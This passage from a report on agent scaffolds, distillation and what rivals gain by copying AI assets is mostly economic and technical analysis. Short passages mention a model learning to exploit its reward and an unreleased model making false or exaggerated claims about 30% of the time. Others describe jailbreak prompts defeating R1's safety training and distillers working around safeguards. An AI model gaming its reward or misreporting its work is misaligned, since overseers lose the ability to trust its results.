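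A forum post by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on several kinds of agent task. After they adjusted for cost and differences between benchmarks, the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

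The difference probably comes from the choice of scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compare a general scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action with scaffolds built for particular benchmarks. Liu and Han compare three finished products that programmers already use. A badly suited scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Once a scaffold works properly with the model and the task, further improvements seem to add little on bug-fixing tasks.

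Agents can behave differently in different scaffolds even when the average difference in results is small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds and found that each scaffold had its own typical failures with both models. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to idle until time ran out.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

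Only the Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves. It also used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol worked out each game again on every move because ARC Prize's official harness discarded its reasoning after each action. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations. In July, OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages tripled Sol's score and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

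| Model and games | ARC Prize's standard setup | Reasoning kept and old context summarised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two rows use different games, and OpenAI measured Sol's scores itself, so the comparison between models is rough. The harness helped both models a lot, but Sol, the older model, scored well below Astra even when only Sol had the better memory. Sol also scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for an average human tester.

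Many reports confused the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison changed both the model and the harness.

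Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the fairer figure depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general AI should be able to cope with them. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and the Standard harness removes it. The 99.9% figure is therefore a better guide to what a customer with the right settings could get, and it is also more relevant for a safety test.

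Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, using the company's scaffold. The figure comes from the scaffold's maker and needs independent confirmation.

### Scaffolds that models write

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened. The developer supplied only a place to run code, and the model built the rest of the scaffold during the task.

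Models can also improve a scaffold before anyone uses it. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) defines this as repeatedly editing another agent's code and testing the result. The weights stay fixed while a second model reads records of failed attempts, proposes a change and keeps it if the score improves. *EMHO* (2026) describes two such systems. Meta-Harness searches possible versions of the scaffold's code, using the source code and results of earlier versions. Self-Harness looks for a particular model's weaknesses and keeps a change only if tests show that it hasn't broken something else.

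The instructions for the optimising model can be short. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the model must produce one new mechanism at a time, such as intercepting the agent's submission and returning it with feedback. The mechanism must not contain reference repairs or facts about particular tasks, since those would raise the score without improving the scaffold.

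*AGL-SKILL* (2026) suggests that optimising an agent's written skills no longer needs a specialised method. Coding agents given an agent to improve, some training tasks and a budget, but no guidance on how to proceed, beat the strongest published method on all five benchmarks. However, the paper notes that agents need a measure of their progress, which is hard to provide for much professional work. People also still have a role in some systems, such as *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), where a person approves the first version of the scaffold before the model starts to change it.

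If a model can write a good scaffold for itself in an afternoon, the scaffold-writing skill is in its weights, and a hand-built scaffold gives its owner less of an advantage.

### Whether training absorbs the scaffold

Step-by-step prompting lost most of its value once developers trained models to reason that way by default. Many people expect the same to happen to other parts of the scaffold as developers use reinforcement learning to train models inside scaffolds.

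There is good evidence that this is happening to planning and tool choice. Fan and colleagues' planning instructions nearly doubled the smallest model's score but had no effect on the others' scores. The models differ in size rather than generation, so the result shows that stronger models need less help, but not that training on plans is the reason.

Liu and Han offer a more direct test with Claude Opus 5. They removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one run, removed its command line in another, and used a year-old version of Claude Code in a third. In each run, Opus 5 solved within one task of its usual total on a set of 45. That set is too small to detect a small difference, but a year of work on the scaffold evidently made no large difference for this model on these tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found no significant gain for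 a fixed model while token use nearly doubled.

Some parts of the scaffolding can't move into the weights. A model can learn when to run a test, but it still needs a computer to run it on and permission to use that computer. It can learn to take good notes, but something outside the model has to store them, because its weights don't change while it works. This is why the ARC-AGI-3 gap was so large even for Astra, one of the most capable models available. Astra could have used its earlier reasoning, but the Standard harness had discarded it.

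Training can also make a model more dependent on its scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the base models varied much less. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between improving the scaffold and training the model, so that each adapts to the other. Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds will stay important or become more so. They also speculate that developing models and scaffolds together could concentrate the AI industry. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, while a company that controls only the model or only the scaffold can't do both.

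So far, the advantage of owning both the model and the scaffold looks small on bug-fixing tasks. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. A DeepSeek model did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the three outside ones.

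How long a scaffold's advantage lasts therefore depends on what it provides. Better instructions, planning prompts and tool descriptions may help for only one or two generations of models, and they can become a burden if they use tokens that a newer model doesn't need. Memory, tools and access to a company's systems stay useful for longer, although the software for them is often simple. OpenAI's fix for ARC-AGI-3, for example, was two settings that any of its API customers can turn on. Training the model and scaffold together could give an advantage that lasts as long as the developer keeps updating both. A rival with only the scaffold, such as someone using Claude Code's leaked source code, would get little of that advantage.

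## What a rival obtains by copying weights, outputs, methods or code

Suppose a rival company obtains five of a leading developer's assets, one at a time: the base model's weights, the finished model's weights, a large set of the finished model's outputs, the scaffold's source code, and the training methods with their RL environments. The rival has good engineers and enough chips to run a large model, but only a tenth of the leader's compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

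| Asset | What the rival can do on the first day | What it still lacks | Can it build the next model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base weights | Run a model that continues text | All post-training, a scaffold | It can build a new finished model on the same base, but not a better base |
| Final weights | Run the finished model | The leader's scaffold, data and methods | Partly, by training the copy further |
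| Outputs | Start training a student model | A base model for the student, its own reinforcement learning | It can approach the teacher, but probably not pass it |
| Scaffold code | Connect its own model to a working agent | The leader's model | The code helps very little |
| Methods and RL environments | Start a training run | A base model, compute and time | Yes, within the limits of its compute |

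### Base weights

A rival that copied the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, would avoid the computation of pretraining and the work of collecting and cleaning the text. The model has 671 billion weights, which would fill about 670 gigabytes at one byte each. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it uses 37 billion weights per token, so pretraining took roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

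A good base model also makes gains from reinforcement learning possible. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts to run reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion weights or more. But size isn't the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in maths, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

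A rival that copies only the pretrained weights starts with a model that may answer a bug report with another bug report. The rival still has to do all the post-training, which took 147,000 GPU-hours for R1. That would take about 12 days on 512 GPUs if the rival already knew what to do.

The rival can then build a finished model that differs from the leader's and may be better at some tasks, as Cursor did with Moonshot's open weights. But the rival needs its own pretraining programme to make a better base model, because the weights don't record which texts the leader chose or which training settings it used.

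### Final weights

Post-training changes the weights, so a copy of the final weights includes the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a copy of the base weights does not. The table compares the base and final weights of DeepSeek's models. The AIME figure for the base weights is R1-Zero's score at the start of its reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base weights (DeepSeek-V3-Base) | Final weights (DeepSeek-R1) |
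| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder knowledge and reasoning questions | 64.4% | 84.0% |
| IF-Eval, following precise instructions | 58.6% | 83.3% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 20.1% | 30.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 87.1% | 90.8% |

The comparison is rough because base models usually need different prompts. But a rival with the final weights clearly starts far ahead of one with the base model in maths and following instructions, and only slightly ahead in general knowledge.

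A rival that copies the weights can use the model immediately. DeepSeek's published instructions describe how to run R1 on two servers with eight H800 chips each, which would cost $32 an hour at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The rival can also read the model's full reasoning, see the probability it gives to every possible next token, and fine-tune the model.

A rival that copies the weights doesn't get the software that the leader runs around the model, which may include safety systems as well as the scaffold. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions by itself and to 8.5% with a separate risk control system. With prompts designed to defeat the model's safety training, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. DeepSeek also acknowledges that further fine-tuning could weaken the protections inside a public model.

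Copying the final weights helps a rival somewhat in building its next model. The rival can continue reinforcement learning from where the leader stopped. It can also have the model write training data or do some of its research programming, although with a tenth of the compute it can run far fewer copies than the leader. For some purposes the base weights may be a better starting point, since reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model tries. If the leader's next model uses a new, larger base, the rival can't get that base by training the old one further.

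RAND, an American research organisation, calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer, because a thief could use them to directly exploit the developer's investment in data, algorithms and compute. This is less true of future models than of the current one, since the weights contain the results of the research but not the methods that produced them.

RAND's report on protecting model weights lists 38 ways to attack them and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most leading developers were finishing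 level 2 and moving towards level 3. The developers haven't published this information, so the estimate is one person's judgement, and it may be out of date. If the estimate is right, these developers could not count on keeping out a determined state.

### How distillation works

Outputs are much easier to obtain than weights, because the leader sells them. The rival can use them to train a model of its own through distillation:

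1. It chooses a student, which can be its own base model or one that somebody else has published.
2. It collects prompts that cover the skills it wants. For programming, these could be bug reports with the repositories they refer to.
3. The teacher answers each prompt, and the rival stores the answers. For the equation bug, an answer would be the whole session of searches, edits and tests.
4. It removes bad answers. A program can check a maths result or run a test suite, but an essay needs a human or a model to judge it.
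5. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that another model wrote. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P_student(yₜ | x, all tokens of the answer before yₜ)

The teacher's next token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gives it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore has the strongest effect where the student would have produced a different token, for example where the teacher goes back to check a step and the student would have continued.

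Distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning because the student model gets a target for every token, rather than one pass-or-fail result for a whole attempt.

Epoch AI considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this kind of training. In a stricter version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Those probabilities show which other tokens were nearly as likely, so the student gets more information from each token. A rival with the final weights can do this easily, but a customer who sees only text can't.

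Many commercial services show only a summary of a model's reasoning. In experiments on small models, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that summaries can still teach a student model that then gets its own reinforcement learning (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### What the students learned from R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on 800,000 samples it had produced with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on these models. The table shows the results for those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) for comparison.

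| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
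| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The largest Qwen student came within about 7 points of its teacher, R1, on AIME and within about 9 on the science and programming tests. The smallest lacked most of R1's ability on hard maths and programming. On MATH-500, an easier test, scores fell little until the student was very small. An easy test can therefore make a small copy look much closer to the original than it is.

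DeepSeek calls it remarkable that a student model with 1.5 billion weights outperformed the best closed models in maths. The same model scored well below GPT-4o in science and programming. Its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test with four options per question, is not far above the 25% that random guessing would score.

The teacher, R1, has about 21 times as many weights as the largest Qwen student, which gives it far more room to store knowledge. Epoch AI lists R1 at 37 billion weights, which makes the student look almost as big, but that figure counts only the weights R1 uses for each token.

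The choice of student model also matters. After the same training, a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student, which has less than half as many weights. But the Llama student scored higher than the Qwen student in science, at 65.2%.

To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. The distilled model also did better on every other test in the comparison. For a model of this size with a much stronger teacher available, distillation was the better use of compute.

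Distilling R1 also required very little compute and money. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 4 billion tokens of text, or 5,000 tokens per sample if the rival used 800,000 samples. Training a 32-billion-weight student on that text once takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base took more than 4,000 times as much. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the teacher's answers would cost $40,000.

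This calculation leaves out the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for. Outputs can replace much of the post-training, but a rival without a good base model would have to pretrain one or find a published one. As open base models improve, a set of outputs becomes more useful.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how far distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. On GPQA Diamond, the models distilled from R1 seem to match models that used several times as much pretraining compute, and on MATH they seem to match models that used orders of magnitude more. The large gap between these results suggests that neither test measures general ability well, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence.

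Two examples give weak evidence of how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model did much worse on some benchmarks. These savings in data and model size don't convert neatly into compute.

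From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation could let a developer match results that would otherwise take several times as much compute. If the factor were 4, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could do as well as a company with four tenths, but the leader would still have 2.5 times as much effective compute.

Several problems could make the real saving smaller:

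- Small students can't hold everything the teacher can do. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.
- A student may do well on the benchmarks its training resembles and worse elsewhere.
- Knowledge suffers in particular. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require them to recall many facts.
- The leader could keep its best model for itself or sell it only to selected customers, which would leave the rival with an older teacher.

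Epoch AI also cautions that the rival will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning. A student model that copies finished answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This matters more for agents, because one wrong command affects every later step. Javaheri and colleagues found that small models did better with distillation followed by reinforcement learning than with either alone. DeepSeek likewise expected reinforcement learning to improve its student models substantially.

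A rival with a set of copied outputs can begin training immediately and may have a strong model within weeks. Whether it can overtake the leader depends on what it adds afterwards. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The scaffold's code and the Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a scaffold for its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a debugging file in a routine update pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no sensitive customer data was exposed. The leak exposed the scaffold's code but not the model's weights (Fortune, 2026).

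By the time Anthropic removed Claude Code's leaked source code, programmers had made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* describes how one developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rebuild the core design in Python and published the result before sunrise.

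The code contains more than 40 tools with their own permission checks. The agent's memory consists of a short index that stays in the context window, notes that the agent opens as needed, and searchable logs. When a session gets too long, the scaffold first shortens old tool outputs, then writes a structured summary, and finally compresses the whole conversation and adds back recent files and current plans. Much of this resembles published designs, such as the scaffold Fan and colleagues tested.

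A rival with this code can connect its own model to it on the first day, but that model has not been trained to use Claude Code's particular tools and instructions. The rival still lacks Claude, though it could buy access like any other customer.

VentureBeat called the Claude Code leak a "literal blueprint" for a commercially viable agent, and put the product's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion. Axios called the leak a free engineering education for competitors, but didn't expect it to sink Anthropic.

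Anthropic's plans may have been more valuable to competitors than the existing code. AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source* counts 44 switches for features in development, about 20 of them for features built but not released. These included an agent that keeps working in the background and a process that tidies its memory while the user is away. The files also contained internal test results, in which one version of an unreleased model made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Competitors could learn from this which problems Anthropic was working on and which it had not yet solved.

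*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of several scaffolds in April and July 2026 and found a good deal of imitation. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where a user's own program can intervene before or after an action. Codex also gained a tool that imports Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, can now read Claude Code's plugin format.

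These changes don't show that OpenAI or OpenHands used the leaked code, although the timing fits the leak. Programmers need to know the hook names and plugin format to extend Claude Code, so competitors could have learned them without the leak. An importer makes it easier for customers to switch products but doesn't make the agent better at programming.

Scaffold code was also available from many other sources. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) analyses the March 2026 source code of five competing scaffolds, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic offers a software library with Claude Code's tools, main loop and context management. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interprets OpenAI's decision to publish parts of its scaffold as a bet that the advantage lies in the model and in reaching customers. In its view, Anthropic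 implied the opposite by keeping its own scaffold closed.

The evidence on performance favours OpenAI's bet, at least for bug fixing. In Liu and Han's controlled tests, Claude Code and the tiny mini-SWE-agent solved almost the same share of tasks. Barbaste and colleagues attribute much of the extra code in commercial scaffolds to safety, error recovery, cost control and ways to add features. A commercial product needs all of these, so the leak could have saved a competitor months of engineering, but there is no clear evidence that it made any competitor's agent solve more tasks.

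The code does little to help the rival build its next model. The rival could use it as part of an RL environment, as Cursor does when it trains its models inside its own scaffold, but would still have to supply the tasks and graders.

### Training methods and RL environments

A rival that obtains only the leader's methods and environments gets instructions, training code, a large collection of tasks and the programs that grade them. It has no new model to run or sell until it trains one, which requires a base model and enough compute. But it can improve the methods and environments and use them with different base models, which makes them the most useful of the five assets for building the next model.

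A method can stop being exclusive within months even if its developer publishes little about it. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its recipe four months later. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

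DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once somebody had shown that it was possible.

It is hard to tell how much of rivals' speed in catching up with o1 came from copying outputs and how much from working out the method. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text included some answers from OpenAI's models, which may have helped. But Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning still improved that model a great deal, so the central method works without copying a reasoning model's outputs.

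Another limitation of these dates is that they start from the public announcement, and some followers may have begun work earlier. OpenAI's public lead over DeepSeek lasted four months, but DeepSeek may have taken a different amount of time to work out the method.

Unpublished methods are valuable mainly because they save experiments. DeepSeek tried to reward individual steps of reasoning, but it had trouble defining a step and deciding whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the reward. DeepSeek also tried to search through partial answers, much as AlphaGo searches through moves, but there were too many possible continuations and it couldn't train a good enough model to judge them. It published both failures, so others can avoid them. A leading developer probably has many such failures that it hasn't published.

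Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can learn from what others have released. Suppose a rival uses 80% of its compute for experiments and 20% for its final run. If the leader's methods made half of those experiments unnecessary, the rival could triple the compute for its final run. If they made all of them unnecessary, it could increase that compute fivefold, but the final run would still be only as large as that of a company with five times the compute and the same 80/20 split. The methods may also make each unit of compute more effective, but the leader already has that benefit.

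Knowledge is hard to contain because researchers talk to each other, change employers and read what competitors publish. This helps followers, but it also helps leaders, who can hire researchers from smaller companies and read the papers of open developers such as DeepSeek. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for living costs. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared knowledge is enough to cancel a tenfold compute advantage.

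Copied methods also take time to use. If a training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve, even if the rival understands the methods on the first day. A rival that already had suitable base weights could shorten this delay, because it would only need to do the post-training.

Copied environments would save the rival a good deal of work, because training a general agent requires a large variety of tasks with reliable graders. A single environment may not be hard to build, as DeepSeek wrote of one for tool use in its R1 paper.

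However, the collection would become less useful as the rival's model learned to solve nearly every task in it. The copied environments could bring the rival's model to roughly the level the leader's reached with them, and perhaps somewhat higher if the rival had a better base model. After that, the rival would have to write harder tasks and reliable graders itself.

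## How quickly copying closes the gap

A rival needs time to turn copied methods into a finished model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Many people still expect rivals to catch up fast. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of a leading model's advantage comes from methods that its developer applies after pretraining.
2. Those methods cost less to reproduce than to discover.
3. A rival can obtain them from the leader's outputs, publications, former staff or stolen files.
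4. The rival has enough compute to use them.

If all four are true, a rival should match each new level of ability within months of its release. The best example is DeepSeek-R1, which equalled o1 on AIME 2024 four months after OpenAI introduced o1. R1's post-training took only 147,000 GPU-hours. Training runs have grown much larger since then, and leading developers guard their models more closely.

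### What it costs to repeat the leader's training

Post-training now takes much of the leading developers' compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates from SemiAnalysis, an outside firm, that OpenAI and Anthropic together devoted about 5% of their compute to post-training and 67% to pretraining in early 2024. SemiAnalysis projects 55% for post-training and 7% for pretraining in late 2026.

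The figures support the claim that much of a leader's advantage lies in post-training, but they weaken the claim that rivals can repeat that training with little compute. If a leader uses half its compute on reinforcement learning, a rival that knows exactly how to replicate the training still needs the compute to run the rollouts.

But the rival can skip the leader's failed experiments, and some of what it needs gets cheaper while it waits. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes two hypothetical developers, identical except that one waits a few months, buys the same RL environments for a tenth of the price, and can spend the savings elsewhere. That discount is also hypothetical, but ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the newest datasets and environments more widely, and far more cheaply, some months later. A model that has learned from the leader's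 answers also starts reinforcement learning with a higher success rate, so it wastes fewer rollouts.

Reproducing a method therefore still costs less than discovering it, but R1's very low cost is no longer a good guide to the difference.

### Ways of obtaining the methods

The leader's outputs are the easiest source for a rival to copy. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. In September, Anthropic reported much larger volumes from five developers.

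| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Both the counts and the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. The counts also don't measure how many exchanges became useful training data. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes in the model's architecture instead.

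Even so, the claimed volumes are far larger than some successful distillation has needed. DeepSeek trained its student models on only 800,000 answers, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and agrees with Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, that this many could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

Former staff seem to be a weaker source, at least for China. Qian cites research finding that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She estimates that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American developers do. But a few returning researchers can bring a lot of knowledge with them, which a head count doesn't measure.

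The leader can also withhold its best model, so that a rival has to learn from an older or weaker one. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a company that earns its money by selling access can't withhold everything for long. The blogger scaling01 (2026) speculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells widely, is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, a rival could get some of Mythos Preview's abilities by distilling Fable 5.

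### New defences against distillation

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI published its own results on 20 November. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports in *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究* (2026) that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

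Both companies measured their own defences, but some outside evidence supports their results. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, cited by unwire.hk, quoted a researcher at a large Chinese company as saying that getting useful data may now take ten attempts where it once took one. That matches the lower end of Anthropic's range. A person who works in AI data told 36Kr that the effect on Chinese models could be greater than that of chip limits.

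A 90 to 99% reduction would still leave between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's claimed 151 million exchanges. Even the lower number is more than DeepSeek used for its student models. But those models learned mostly maths, programming and science from complete reasoning. A general agent needs much more varied data, and the defences specifically remove the reasoning.

ChinaTalk points out that hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. If a maths answer is a single number, nearly everything a student model could learn from is in the reasoning. But when Claude fixes a bug, the customer has to see the commands it writes and the code it changes. A rival can keep the sessions that pass their tests, train on them, and then run its own reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that even summaries of reasoning can teach a student model, which also suggests that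 hiding the full reasoning gives only partial protection. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

Anthropic's defences might also cost it about 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times.

In late November, Reuters reported the first signs of delay, in an article carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. According to the report, Zhipu AI had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month but had not, partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot had also reportedly slowed down and begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. The report relies on unnamed people, and neither company confirmed it. Moonshot's reported switch shows why one developer's defences have limited effect while a comparable model can still be copied.

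### Government responses

The US government has supported the companies' efforts. In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum on curbing distillation, and both houses of Congress were considering bills, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies whose covert, large-scale distillation amounted to intellectual property theft.

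Calling the distillation campaigns "theft" overstates how clear the law is. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged the campaigns a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation. Reuters describes distillation itself as legal and common around the world.

Chinese officials reject most of the accusation. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it involved intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. On 27 July China's Commerce Ministry said that the American claims lacked a factual and legal basis, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. On 1 August an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main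 journal of theory, went further and presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to the whole world, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

### A tenfold shortage of compute

A rival that has the methods still needs chips. Epoch AI's main objection to fast catch-up is that many Chinese and open-model developers have about a tenth of a leading company's compute, and it doubts that copying can fully make up the difference. The gap between the top American and Chinese developers may be even larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

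IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months, and a tenfold advantage would give about 11 months. IFP then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which equals two doublings, or a factor of 4 in compute. This agrees with Epoch AI's tentative conclusion that distillation saves "several times" the compute.

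MIRI's figures for catch-up progress give a similar result. If the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 each year, a rival with a sixteenth of the compute can reach that level after 12 months. At MIRI's higher rate, a factor of 60 each year, it takes about 8 months. The comparison with IFP is rough, because MIRI counts the compute for one training run and IFP counts all the compute a company can use.

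A rival may also try to develop more efficient methods of its own. DeepSeek invented GRPO, for example, and a shortage of chips gives a company good reason to use them efficiently. Epoch AI doubts that this favours the rival overall, because leading companies can run more experiments, but it accepts that a breakthrough as large as the first reasoning models could change the result.

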